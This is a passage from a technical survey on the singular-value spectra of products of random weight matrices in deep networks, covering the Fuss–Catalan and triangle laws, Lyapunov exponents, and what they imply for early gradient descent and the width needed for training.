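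With unequal widths, the same count gives a relative variance of about $n_0\sum_l 1/n_l$. For the network with widths 784, 1,000, 1,000 and 10, this is about 80. Nearly all of it comes from the last layer, whose width of 10 allows at most ten of the 784 eigenvalues to be nonzero.

### The Fuss–Catalan law

As the width grows at a fixed depth, the eigenvalues of $L$ square layers approach a definite distribution, the Fuss–Catalan law. Penson and Życzkowski (2011), in *Product of Ginibre matrices*, derived an explicit density for every $L$. The law takes its name from its moments, since the average $k$-th power of an eigenvalue is the Fuss–Catalan number

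$$m_k=\frac{1}{Lk+1}\binom{Lk+k}{k}.$$

The first two are $m_1=1$ and $m_2=L+1$, so the mean is 1 and the variance is $L$, as the entry count predicted. The eigenvalues fill the interval from 0 to

$$\frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L},$$

which is close to $e(L+\tfrac12)$ for deep products. Near zero the density grows like $x^{-L/(L+1)}$, so more and more eigenvalues crowd towards zero as layers are added. For a single layer the density is $\sqrt{1-x/4}\,/(\pi\sqrt x)$, the square case of the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on large random matrices.

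| Depth | Variance | Upper edge | Median eigenvalue | Eigenvalues above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.65 | 39% |
| 2 | 2 | 6.75 | 0.32 | 31% |
| 10 | 10 | 28.5 | 0.0011 | 15% |
| 100 | 100 | 273 | $8\times10^{-31}$ | 3% |

With ten layers, half of the principal directions shrink by a factor of 30 or more, and the few that grow keep the average at 1. The row for depth 100 applies only when the layers are much wider than 100.

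This spread appears within every wide network, not only across the collection of all networks. *Replica method for eigenvalues of real Wishart product matrices* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2022) compares the limiting densities for one and two layers with histograms of eigenvalues from single random draws, each with 2,048 eigenvalues, and the two agree closely.

The weights need not be Gaussian. Alexeev, Götze and Tikhomirov (2010), in *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Singular Values*, proved that the distribution of the eigenvalues, averaged over draws, converges to this law for independent real or complex entries with mean zero and equal variance that satisfy a Lindeberg condition. This condition requires that, for any fixed multiple of $\sqrt n$ standard deviations, the entries larger than it contribute a vanishing share of the variance. Weights of $\pm1/\sqrt n$, for example, satisfy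 it. The theorem also covers rectangular layers whose widths keep fixed ratios, provided the first is the narrowest.

Sharing the weights does not change the limiting law either. Penson and Życzkowski cite a proof that the $L$-th power of a single random matrix has the same limiting law as a product of $L$ independent ones, for independent entries with a finite fourth moment. The growth in recurrent networks appears only when the number of steps increases with the width.

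### Where the law comes from

Let $Q$ be the product of all the layers after the first. The eigenvalues of $P^TP=W_1^TQ^TQW_1$ are the same as those of $(Q^TQ)(W_1W_1^T)$, a product of two symmetric matrices. These generally depend on both the eigenvalues of the two factors and how their eigenvectors line up. For Gaussian weights, the eigenvectors of $W_1W_1^T$ are uniformly random relative to those of $Q^TQ$. In large matrices the effect of this randomness averages out, so the eigenvalues of the two factors determine those of the product. Free probability, a theory of random variables whose order of multiplication matters, gives the rule for combining them.

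The rule uses a generating function of the moments, $w(z)=m_1/z+m_2/z^2+\cdots$. Its inverse function has the form

$$z(w)=\frac{1+w}{w\,S(w)},$$

where $S$ is the S-transform of the distribution. For a product of freely independent matrices, the S-transforms multiply. One square Gaussian layer has $S(w)=1/(1+w)$, so $L$ layers have $S(w)=(1+w)^{-L}$ and

$$z=\frac{(1+w)^{L+1}}{w}.$$

Rewriting this as $w=(1+w)^{L+1}/z$ and expanding in powers of $1/z$ gives $w=1/z+(L+1)/z^2+\cdots$, whose first two coefficients are the mean, $1$, and the second moment, $L+1$. The upper edge is the minimum of $z=(1+w)^{L+1}/w$ over $w>0$. The derivative is zero at $w=1/L$, so the upper edge is $(L+1)^{L+1}/L^L$.

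For layers of any width with the fan-out rule, the equation becomes

$$z=\frac{1+w}{w}\prod_{l=1}^{L}\Big(1+\frac{n_0}{n_l}\,w\Big).$$

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan credit Müller (2002) with the first proof of this result. Their own derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics and is shorter but not rigorous.

### The largest singular value beyond Gaussian weights

The Fuss–Catalan law describes the bulk of the eigenvalues, but a few can lie beyond its edge. For instance, a single huge weight makes the largest singular value of its layer at least as large as that weight, while barely changing the overall distribution. Extending the result about the edge to other weight distributions therefore requires a separate theorem.

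Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Like Hanin and Nica, they represented ReLU by random gates that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the weights. They proved that, at a fixed depth, the ratio of the Jacobian's largest singular value to its value for independent Gaussian weights tends to 1 as the width grows.

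The theorem covers two kinds of weights with mean zero and variance $2/n$. In the first, the entries are independent, and the root mean square of the largest entry, multiplied by $(\ln n)^4$, must tend to zero. This includes weights that take two opposite values and randomly pruned networks, in which most weights are zero and the rest are scaled up to keep the variance at $2/n$. In the second, the entries are Gaussian and may be correlated, but their largest covariance $\rho$ must satisfy $n^{5/2}\rho\ln n\to0$.

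At width 10,000, the second condition requires correlation coefficients far below $10^{-7}$. It cannot be relaxed much, because a random shift common to all the entries, with variance $\rho$, adds a singular value of about $n\sqrt\rho$. This is as large as the original singular values once $\rho$ reaches order $1/n^2$.

The proof replaces one layer at a time with a Gaussian one, keeping the others fixed, and bounds the change in the largest singular value. For two-valued weights, this bound exceeds the quantity it controls even at width 10,000, so the theorem describes the limit but gives no useful error estimate at practical widths.

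With the gates, the free-probability equation becomes $z=(1+w)(1+2w)^L/w$. For ten layers, the upper edge of the spectrum is 54, compared with 28.5 for a linear network. In both cases the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to the depth, so the largest singular value grows like $\sqrt L$. Dadoun and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that the largest singular value grows in proportion to $L$, but that scaling fits the square of the singular value.

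### Fixed width and growing depth

All the results so far keep the depth fixed while the width grows, which Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan call the thermodynamic limit. They call the opposite case, a fixed width and growing depth, the ergodic limit. In the double-scaling limit, both grow together.

In the ergodic limit, the singular values $s_1\geq s_2\geq\cdots\geq s_n$ each grow or shrink exponentially. The theorem of Furstenberg and Kesten gives the rate for the largest one. Valery Oseledets's multiplicative ergodic theorem of 1968 extends it to the rest: with probability one,

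$$\frac1L\ln s_k\to\lambda_k\qquad\text{for every }k.$$

The numbers $\lambda_1\geq\cdots\geq\lambda_n$ are the Lyapunov exponents, and together they form the Lyapunov spectrum. The theorem applies to independent, identically distributed invertible layers under mild conditions on their size, but it does not give the values of the exponents.

Charles Newman found the values for real Gaussian matrices. Liu, Wang and Wang (2018), in *Lyapunov exponent, universality and phase transition for products of random matrices*, state the formula for entries of variance 1. With the critical variance $1/n$ it becomes

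$$\lambda_k=\frac12\left[\psi\Big(\frac{n-k+1}{2}\Big)-\ln\frac n2\right].$$

For $k=1$ this is the digamma formula for the growth of one signal.

The formula for $\lambda_k$ follows from how the network stretches volumes. The product $s_1s_2\cdots s_k$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a $k$-dimensional volume, and in a very deep network almost every $k$-dimensional box grows at this maximal rate. When a box with perpendicular edges of length 1 passes through one Gaussian layer, each further edge contributes only its part perpendicular to the earlier ones, as with the parallelogram spanned by two signals. This part has one degree of freedom fewer than the previous edge's, so the $k$-th edge contributes a factor of $\chi^2_{n-k+1}/n$ to the squared volume. Half the average logarithm of this factor is the difference between the growth rates of $k$-dimensional and $(k-1)$-dimensional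 volume, which is $\lambda_k$.

At width 10, the long-run factors per layer for the squared singular values, $e^{2\lambda_k}$, are

$$0.90,\ 0.80,\ 0.70,\ 0.60,\ 0.50,\ 0.40,\ 0.31,\ 0.21,\ 0.11,\ 0.03.$$

They are almost equally spaced, but small differences between them compound with depth. Over 100 layers, the exponents imply that the largest singular value becomes about 350 times the second and about $10^{75}$ times the smallest.

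Near the top of the spectrum, neighbouring exponents differ by about $1/(2n)$, so the largest singular values separate slowly in wide networks. The two smallest exponents differ by $\tfrac12[\psi(1)-\psi(\tfrac12)]=\ln2$ at every width, so the smallest singular value halves with each layer relative to the second smallest.

### The triangle law

For wide layers $\psi(y)$ is close to $\ln y$, so $e^{2\lambda_k}\approx(n-k+1)/n$. The values $s_k^{2/L}$ are then evenly spread between 0 and 1. If $u$ is uniform on that interval, $\sqrt u$ is below $v$ with probability $v^2$. The $L$-th roots of the singular values therefore have the triangular density $2v$ on $[0,1]$. Hanin and Nica credit this law to Newman when depth goes to infinity before width, and to Gabriel Tucci when width goes to infinity first.

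The two routes already agree well at modest depths. For a ten-layer network, the triangle law gives a median squared singular value of $2^{-10}\approx0.00098$, and the Fuss–Catalan law gives 0.0011. The upper edge converges more slowly. At depth 10 the edge is 28.5 and its tenth root is 1.40, while at depth 100 the hundredth root of the edge is 1.06, closer to the limit of 1.

Hanin and Paouris (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products*, gave a rate of convergence to the uniform law for Gaussian matrices of finite size. They also proved that the measured exponents are approximately jointly normal when the depth is large enough relative to the width. *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices* extends the uniform law to non-Gaussian weights, with depth and width growing at any relative rate. For a maximum error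 of $\varepsilon$ in the cumulative distribution, the depth must exceed a constant times $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the width must exceed a constant times $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. The probability of a larger error is then exponentially small in $nL\varepsilon^2/\ln n$.

The theorem requires independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero, a finite fourth moment and a bounded probability density. The density condition excludes two-valued weights, which the fixed-depth theorem of Alexeev and colleagues allows. If a weight can take some value with positive probability, all the entries of a layer can be equal, giving the layer rank one. Such a layer is extremely rare, but a network whose depth is exponential in $n^2$ is likely to contain one.

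The proof shows why the shape of the distribution drops out. For any $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, a layer multiplies the squared $k$-dimensional volume on average by

$$\frac nn\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}\cdots\frac{n-k+1}{n}.$$

This average extends the average Gram matrix from lengths to volumes. Neither depends on the distribution of the entries, as long as they are independent with mean zero and variance $1/n$. The exponents depend on the average logarithm, which varies with the distribution, but this variation becomes negligible for the spectrum as a whole as the width grows.

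### When depth and width grow together

The behaviour of individual singular values depends on the ratio $L/n$, although the overall shape of the spectrum does not. The most precise results are for complex Gaussian matrices, whose squared singular values have an exactly solvable joint distribution. Liu and colleagues used this distribution to find three kinds of behaviour.

When the network is much deeper than it is wide, the logarithms of neighbouring squared singular values near the top of the spectrum are about $L/n$ apart on average. Each logarithm fluctuates by about $\sqrt{L/n}$. As $L/n$ goes to infinity, the gaps become much larger than the fluctuations, and each logarithm approaches a normal distribution around its own centre.

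As $L/n$ goes to zero, the squared singular values become closely spaced and repel one another. The largest then follows the Tracy–Widom law, which also describes the largest eigenvalue of a single large Hermitian random matrix. It stays close to the Fuss–Catalan edge. For ten layers of width 1,000, the scale of its relative fluctuations is about 4%.

If $L/n$ approaches a positive constant, there is a new limiting law for each value of the constant. Liu and colleagues derived a formula for the limiting probabilities of the largest singular value. They expect it to define a proper probability distribution, but did not prove that it falls to zero at the lower end.

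The corresponding exact formulas for real Gaussian matrices are much more complicated. It is an open problem whether other weight distributions lead to the same local laws.

### The free log-normal law for a data set

A data set with fewer inputs than the network has units spans only some of the network's directions. Suppose $m$ inputs with an identity Gram matrix pass through $L$ critical Gaussian layers of width $n$. Li and colleagues found the limiting eigenvalues of the resulting $m\times m$ Gram matrix by first letting $L$ and $n$ grow in proportion with $m$ fixed, then letting $m$ grow with $\tau=Lm/n$ fixed.

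After the first step, with time $t$ equal to the layer number divided by the width, the eigenvalues obey

$$dx_i=\sqrt2\,x_i\,dB_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{x_ix_j}{x_i-x_j}\,dt,$$

where the $B_i$ are independent Brownian motions. The first term is the random growth and decay that makes one signal log-normal. The second is a repulsion that pushes the larger of two eigenvalues up and the smaller down by equal amounts, so it does not change their sum. Each eigenvalue feels $m-1$ such pushes. This is why a large data set spreads out after about $n/m$ layers, while the length of one signal needs about $n$ layers to vary strongly.

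In the second step the random terms average out, and the distribution of the eigenvalues converges to the free log-normal law. Its generating function satisfies

$$z=e^{\tau w}\Big(1+\frac1w\Big).$$

The mean is 1 and the variance is $\tau$. The fixed-depth equation leads to the same formula, because with $n_0=m$ and all other widths equal to $n$, its product is $(1+\tau w/L)^L$, which tends to $e^{\tau w}$ as the depth grows.

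Unlike an ordinary log-normal variable, the eigenvalues stay within a finite interval that excludes zero. The endpoints of this interval are the values of $z$ at $w=\tfrac12\big(-1\pm\sqrt{1+4/\tau}\big)$. The table gives the formula's results for a network with 100 layers of width 10,000, although the formula is a limit for large $m$ and ten inputs are few for that limit.

| Inputs | $\tau$ | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
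|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.076 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0000015 | 30 |

For any one input, this network preserves the squared length to within about 14%. Whether it is close to an isometry therefore depends on how many inputs are considered together.

Li and colleagues tested the law by holding the random layers fixed and training only an output layer with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). Their labels were a random linear function of the last hidden signals plus noise. The predicted errors matched simulations. With signal variance 1, noise variance 1/4 and a penalty of 1/4, their formula gives an error of 0.20 for an isometry, 0.17 at $\tau=1$ and 0.06 at $\tau=10$. This improvement is specific to their set-up, because the labels are strongest in the directions that the network stretches most. For labels unrelated to the network,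 the error also depends on how the labels align with the principal directions, and the eigenvalues do not determine that alignment.

The theorem covers only Gaussian weights and requires linearly independent inputs. It also takes its two limits one after the other. There is still no proof for the case where depth, width and the number of inputs grow together, although a simulation with 200 inputs and five layers of width 10,000 gave results close to the limiting density.

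### How separation aligns the principal directions

Once the singular values are far apart, the layers nearest the output largely determine the directions in which the output varies. Suppose the later layers multiply to $A$ and the earlier ones to $B$, with

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$B$ turns a circle into an ellipse whose longest axis is tilted by about 32 degrees. After multiplication by $A$, the longest axis is tilted by only 0.3 degrees, because the strong stretching in $A$ overrides almost all of $B$'s effect on its direction.

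Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) proved a general version in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*. If the ratios between successive singular values of $A$ tend to zero and $B$ is fixed, the leading output directions of $AB$ converge to those of $A$. The error in each pair of directions shrinks like the ratio of the corresponding singular values. The only other condition is that $B$ does not flatten the leading input directions of $A$, so the entries can have any distribution.

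Haas and colleagues also derived the Lyapunov exponents of Gaussian layers with random 0/1 gates. Their formula is Newman's with $\psi\big((n-k+1)/2\big)$ replaced by the average of $\psi\big((t-k+1)/2\big)$ over $t$, the number of open gates in a layer. The theorem assumes that every layer has at least $r$ open gates, which rules out layers that send every signal to zero, and gives $r$ distinct finite exponents. The existence proof relies on a version of Oseledets's theorem for matrices that need not be invertible. They state that the standard proof carries over to this version, but do not write it out.

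At finite depth the exponents need a correction. For the largest singular value it is

$$\frac1L E[\ln s_1]\approx\lambda_1+\frac{d_1}{L},\qquad d_1=-E\ln|\Omega_{11}|,$$

where $\Omega_{11}$ is one entry of a uniformly random orthogonal matrix. The theorem as printed has a minus sign before the correction, but its proof gives a plus. The plus must be right, because $s_1$ is at least as large as the stretch of any fixed unit vector, and the average logarithm of that stretch is exactly $\lambda_1L$.

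For linear layers of width 128, $\lambda_1=-0.004$ and $d_1=3.06$. At depth 20, the corrected value is 0.15, while the Fuss–Catalan edge implies about 0.10. The correction removes roughly half of the error. The rest remains because the correction assumes well-separated singular values, and the exponents at this width imply that the second singular value falls to a tenth of the first only after about 590 layers.

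The measured alignment was partial for the same reason. Haas and colleagues compared the output directions of a whole linear network of width 128 with those of its upper half, using a coefficient that equals 1 when each direction matches its counterpart. The coefficient was 0.26 for two layers, 0.49 for ten and 0.84 for twenty. Most directions of the whole network were mixtures of a few neighbouring directions of the upper half.

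In gated networks with ten layers, training on handwritten digits strengthened the alignment, and the logarithms of the singular values still changed roughly linearly from layer to layer. Haas and colleagues use these two properties to derive an approximate equation for how each singular value changes during training. They assume that both properties hold throughout training, but they have proved this only for random weights.

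## The first gradient steps

Training changes the weight matrices, but the loss depends only on their product $P$. The change in $P$ at each step depends on the Gram matrices of the layers above and below each weight matrix. The averages of these Gram matrices are known at initialisation, and they give the average first step and a limit on the step size. How long this description stays accurate depends on how quickly training changes the Gram matrices.

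### One step of gradient descent

Let the columns of $X$ be the inputs and the columns of $Y$ the targets, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared entries of $PX-Y$. Its gradient with respect to $P$ is

$$G = P\Sigma - C,\qquad \Sigma = XX^T,\quad C = YX^T.$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs and $C$ the covariance between inputs and targets, apart from a division by the number of examples.

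Since $P = M_lW_lP_{l-1}$, where $M_l$ is the product of the matrices above layer $l$, a small change $E$ in $W_l$ changes $P$ by $M_lEP_{l-1}$. The gradient with respect to $W_l$ is therefore $M_l^TGP_{l-1}^T$, and gradient descent subtracts $\eta$ times this matrix, where $\eta$ is the step size. Adding up the effects of all the layers gives

$$\Delta P = -\eta\sum_{l=1}^{L}A_l\,G\,B_{l-1}+O(\eta^2),\qquad A_l = M_lM_l^T,\quad B_l = P_l^TP_l.$$

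$A_L$ and $B_0$ are the identity. The formula is Proposition 5 of Hacohen and Weinshall, who call $A_l$ and $B_l$ gradient scale matrices. They extended a derivation from Du and Hu's *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2019).

With a single weight matrix the step is just $-\eta G$. Additional layers mix the entries of $G$. In the earlier example with two layers of width 2, the product has rows $(2,2)$ and $(1,2)$. Suppose that $\Sigma = I$ and that the correct map has rows $(1,2)$ and $(1,2)$, so only the top left entry is wrong. Then

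$$A_1G+GB_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\eta=0.01$, the wrong entry moves from 2 to 1.95, but two entries that were already correct move to 1.99 and 0.98.

### The average first step

Now average over random initialisations. Each term in the sum splits into two parts, $A_lP\Sigma B_{l-1}$ and $-A_lCB_{l-1}$. In the first part, $W_l$ occurs exactly once, inside $P$, because $A_l$ contains only later layers and $B_{l-1}$ only earlier ones. Its average is therefore zero. In the second part, $A_l$ and $B_{l-1}$ are independent, and their averages are $\alpha_l I$ and $\beta_{l-1}I$, with the constants from the average Gram matrix. So, to first order in $\eta$,

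$$E[\Delta P]=\eta\,\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l\beta_{l-1}\Big)\,C.$$

On average, then, the first step moves $P$ in the direction of the input–output covariance, which is also the direction in which a single weight matrix would move if it started at zero. The sum simplifies, because

$$\alpha_l\beta_{l-1}=n_1n_2\cdots n_{L-1}\prod_{k\neq l}\sigma_k^2 .$$

For the network with widths 784, 1,000, 1,000 and 10, the entry variances make a large difference:

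| Entry variance | Sum of $\alpha_l\beta_{l-1}$ |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000 in every layer | 3 |
| Fan-in | 3.6 |
| Glorot and Bengio | 5.3 |
| Fan-out | 201 |

The fan-out rule gives the last layer's weights a variance of 1/10, which makes the backward signal in the lower layers large. With the same $\eta$, the average first step is 67 times as long as in the first row.

In a single network, unlike in the average, the part containing $P$ does not vanish, and it moves the network's random initial map towards zero. The sum also varies between networks. With one input coordinate, one output coordinate and ten layers of hidden width 100, its mean is 10 at critical scaling and its standard deviation is about 3.4.

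### Why the step size must fall as 1/L

In a wide network of fixed depth at critical scaling, the entries of every $A_l$ and $B_{l-1}$ in the sum are close to those of the identity. The step is then approximately

$$\Delta P\approx-\eta L\,G.$$

A deep network with step size $\eta$ thus behaves like a single matrix with step size $\eta L$. Along a principal direction of the inputs with eigenvalue $d_j$ of $\Sigma$, each step multiplies the error in $P$ by $1-\eta Ld_j$. The error shrinks in every direction only if $\eta < 2/(Ld_1)$, where $d_1$ is the largest eigenvalue, so the largest usable step size is $L$ times smaller than for a single matrix.

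Du and Hu's condition, $\eta\le n_L/(3Ld_1)$, has the same factor of $1/L$. The output width $n_L$ appears because they draw all the weights with variance 1 and divide the output by a fixed number, which makes the sum in front of $G$ about $L/n_L$ instead of $L$.

### Large principal components first

Hacohen and Weinshall proved three theorems about how long this approximation holds. Their Theorem 6 fixes the input and output widths and the number of steps, and lets the smallest hidden width $m$ grow. Under their choice of entry variances, each entry of $B_1,\ldots,B_{L-1}$ and $A_1,\ldots,A_{L-1}$ then converges in probability to the matching entry of the identity, up to an error of order $\eta^2$.

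Theorem 7 draws the consequence for $P$. Rotate the inputs so that the coordinate axes are their principal directions. The $j$-th column $p_j$ of $P$ then follows

$$p_j^{(t)}\approx\lambda_j^t\,p_j^{(0)}+(1-\lambda_j^t)\,p_j^{\text{opt}},\qquad \lambda_j=1-\eta Ld_j,$$

where $p_j^{\text{opt}}$ is the column of the best linear map. (The printed theorem has $t+1$ on the left, but its proof gives $t$.) The network loses the random start and approaches the solution at the same rate, and this rate is highest for the directions in which the inputs vary most. With five layers, $\eta=0.001$ and eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the error halves at every step in the first direction and every 138 steps in the second.

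Theorem 8 covers a later stage, in which the $B_l$ are still close to the identity but the $A_l$ are not. With $A^{(t)}$ for the sum of the $A_l$ at step $t$, its long formula amounts to

$$p_j^{(t+1)}-p_j^{\text{opt}}\approx\big(I-\eta d_jA^{(t)}\big)\big(p_j^{(t)}-p_j^{\text{opt}}\big).$$

The outputs now affect one another, but $d_j$ still determines the speed. Hacohen and Weinshall call this pattern principal-component bias. Ordinary linear regression by gradient descent has the same bias, so depth does not cause it. Their contribution is to show that it persists in a deep network, even though the loss is not convex.

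The rates depend on the inputs and not the labels, whereas in the networks that Saxe and colleagues solved, the strength of each component of the task determines how fast the network learns it. Their inputs had equal variances, so principal-component bias could not appear.

To test the prediction, Hacohen and Weinshall trained ten five-layer linear networks of width 1,024 to distinguish cats from dogs. They departed from the theory by using Glorot and Bengio's initialisation, a different loss and random batches of data. The weights along the larger principal components still reached their best values sooner, and the differences between the ten networks also disappeared sooner along those components. This ordering disappeared when the researchers rescaled the images so that all principal components had equal variance.

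Two further experiments are consistent with the theory. Two-layer linear networks learned randomly shuffled labels more slowly than true labels, but this difference disappeared once the principal components had equal variance. Early stopping helped more when the researchers amplified the smallest 1.5% of the components tenfold than when they amplified the largest. The effect is weaker in nonlinear networks. Different networks learned the images in a similar order, and giving the components equal variance only partly removed this similarity.

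### When the Gram matrices leave the identity

Theorem 7 fixes the number of steps first and then allows the step size to be as small as necessary, so as stated it would hold even if the network barely moved. The orders of magnitude are more informative, because $P$ changes by order $\eta$ while the Gram matrices change only by order $\eta^2$. Hacohen and Weinshall warn that the constants hidden in these orders grow with time, and that in a network of fixed width the approximation eventually fails, perhaps before training finishes.

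A small case shows how this happens. Take one input coordinate, one output coordinate and a wide hidden layer, with $n_1\sigma^2=1$ in both layers. At the start $P$ is close to 0, and $A_1$ and $B_1$ are numbers close to 1. Under very small gradient steps, $A_1-B_1$ stays constant and

$$\frac{dB_1}{dP}=\frac{P}{B_1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad B_1=\sqrt{1+P^2}.$$

If the correct map is multiplication by 0.1, $B_1$ ends at 1.005. If it is multiplication by 3, $B_1$ ends at 3.2, and widening the hidden layer or taking smaller steps does not change this. The approximation therefore holds until the end of training only if the correct map is small compared with the scale of the initial weights.

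In a second experiment, Hacohen and Weinshall measured $A_3$ and $B_3$ in ten five-layer networks of width 1,024, trained on small photographs of five kinds of mammal. Both stayed near their initial averages for much of the training. $A_3$ moved away around the time test accuracy peaked, at about 100 passes through the data, but $B_3$ never did. They describe $A_3$ as moving away shortly before the peak in the text, but after it in the figure caption.

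They attribute the difference to the error terms, which are larger for the $A_l$ because a photograph has many more coordinates than there are classes. There may also be a simpler reason. In a network with one hidden layer, small gradient steps change the traces of $A_1$ and $B_1$ by exactly the same amount. With five outputs and 3,072 inputs, this change is spread over five diagonal entries in $A_1$ but 3,072 in $B_1$, so on average a diagonal entry of $A_1$ changes about 600 times as much.

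Closeness entry by entry also does not make the matrices close as a whole. In these networks $B_1$ to $B_4$ are $3{,}072\times3{,}072$ matrices of rank at most 1,024, so at least two thirds of their eigenvalues are zero. At the first step, the off-diagonal entries of the $B_l$ add noise to each row of $\Delta P$. The recursion for two perpendicular inputs gives noise in each coordinate of about 3% of the length of the corresponding row of $C$, which adds up to nearly twice the length of that row over all 3,072 coordinates. This noise has little effect on the predictions, because photographs vary very little in most of these directions. The theory should therefore describe the large principal components much better than the small ones.

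### How wide is wide enough?

Du and Hu proved that a sufficiently wide network reaches the best possible loss. They write the outputs on the training data as one long vector. Each step changes this vector by $-\eta K$ times the current error, plus terms of higher order in $\eta$. The matrix $K$ is the network's neural tangent kernel, and it combines all the $A_l$ with the Gram matrices $X^TB_{l-1}X$ of the signals entering layer $l$. If the eigenvalues of $K$ stay between two positive bounds, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

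The bounds at initialisation come from the concentration of products of random matrices. For a fixed input and $q$ Gaussian layers of width $m$, the signal's length stays within 10% of its critical value except with probability $e^{-cm/q}$, where $c$ is a constant. Under the log-normal law, the logarithm of the length has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{q/(2m)}$, so with ten layers of width 2,000, about 95% of draws fall within the 10% range.

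Du and Hu next extend the bound from one vector to all the relevant directions. A product that ends at the output acts, in the backward direction, on vectors with only $n_L$ coordinates, so a finite set of directions that comes close to every other direction is small enough for the bound to hold on the whole set at once. The singular values of every such product lie within 20% of their critical value. The same is true of the products applied to the inputs, if their singular values are measured relative to those of the data. Products of inner layers alone can be far from an isometry, and Du and Hu show only that their largest singular value is at most of order $\sqrt L$. This is enough because the proof uses these products only to bound the effect of changes in the weights.

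The rest of the proof is by induction on the steps. As long as the loss falls geometrically, the total movement of each weight matrix stays below a limit that does not depend on the width, while the initial matrices grow with the width. The products therefore keep nearly the same singular values, and the loss keeps falling. In the small case above, Du and Hu's scaling replaces $\sqrt{1+P^2}$ with $\sqrt{1+P^2/m}$. This is why Du and Hu can follow training to the end, whereas with Hacohen and Weinshall's entry variances, the Gram matrices change by an amount that does not shrink as the width grows.

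Let $r$ be the rank of the data and $\kappa$ the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of $X^TX$. Up to logarithmic factors, and if the singular values of the best map are bounded, a sufficient width is

$$m\;\geq\;\text{constant}\times L\,r\,\kappa^3\,n_L .$$

Coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss takes on the order of $\kappa\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, the same as for a single matrix. The required width is far too large to be practical. With ten layers, ten outputs, $r=100$ and $\kappa=10$, it is ten million times an unspecified constant. The result matters mainly because the required width grows only in proportion to the depth.

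### Exponential time in narrow networks

*Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studies networks of width 1. With 50 layers and critical Gaussian weights, the loss gradient with respect to each weight contains the product of the other 49 weights. This product is typically about $3\times10^{-14}$ in magnitude, so gradient descent hardly changes the weights.

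Shamir showed that the gradients remain exponentially small throughout a region around the starting point. Small gradients at the starting point alone would not prove that training is slow, because they might grow after a few steps. Crossing the region takes a number of steps exponential in $L$, even if the step size also grows exponentially with $L$, up to a certain rate. This holds for all but an exponentially small fraction of initialisations, provided the weight distribution has mean zero and variance 1, does not put too much probability near zero, and is not restricted to the values $\pm1$.

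Training also has a slow phase when the weights start close to 1 but the target is negative. To turn a product of about $+1$ into $-1$, gradient descent first shrinks all the weights together. Their product becomes tiny, and progress is slow until one of the weights crosses zero. Shamir proved an exponential lower bound for this case too, and an upper bound for both kinds of start that is also essentially exponential in $L$.

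To test whether wider networks behave the same way, Shamir trained products of two to eight $25\times25$ matrices towards the target $-I$. With critical Gaussian weights, the number of steps grew roughly exponentially with depth. The small singular values of the product are a more likely cause than vanishing signals, because eight layers of width 25 reduce a typical squared length by only about a quarter. The inputs and outputs are as wide as the hidden layers, so the $A_l$ and $B_l$ have eigenvalues close to zero, and some parts of the error shrink very slowly. Du and Hu's condition also fails, since it requires hidden layers much wider than the output.

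*Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) proves a theorem for general narrow networks. Suppose every width, including those of the input and output, is at most of order $L^{1-\gamma}$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 0.9 over Gaussian initialisations, the loss stays between 0.4 and 0.6 times the sum of the squared targets for the first $e^{cL^{\gamma}}$ steps, where $c$ is a positive constant. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5 times this sum, so training makes almost no progress during these steps.

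The proof uses the chi-squared factors, which multiply the signal's squared length. In a layer of width $n$, the corresponding factor for the length itself is on average at most $1-0.1/n$. A run of $L/10$ layers therefore shrinks every signal exponentially in $L^\gamma$, with high probability. The gradient for any weight matrix contains the product of the layers above it and the product of the layers below it, and at least one of these products includes enough layers to be tiny.

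Together the two theorems show that the width needed with Gaussian weights is roughly proportional to the depth. Hu and colleagues found the same relationship when they trained linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700 on synthetic data. A line of constant depth-to-width ratio separated the combinations that trained from those that did not. They also proved that the necessary width does not grow with depth when the weights are orthogonal.

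The earlier results on typical signals reveal a gap in the lower bound. Hu and colleagues assume that the average squared output grows at most like a power of $L$, which they say rules out pathological cases. But when the depth far exceeds the width, the average grows faster than this under both Sussillo and Abbott's random-walk initialisation and Lyapunov initialisation, so the theorem does not apply.

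### The Gram matrix of the gradient

The gradient with respect to one weight matrix is $\Gamma_l=M_l^TGP_{l-1}^T$. Deng and colleagues study its Gram matrix, $\Gamma_l\Gamma_l^T$, because Muon multiplies each update by the inverse square root of this matrix. They assume $\Sigma=I$ and Gaussian weights of variance 1, and write the target as a fixed linear map $P^*$. They prove that the average of $\Gamma_l\Gamma_l^T$ is exactly a multiple of the identity for every hidden layer.

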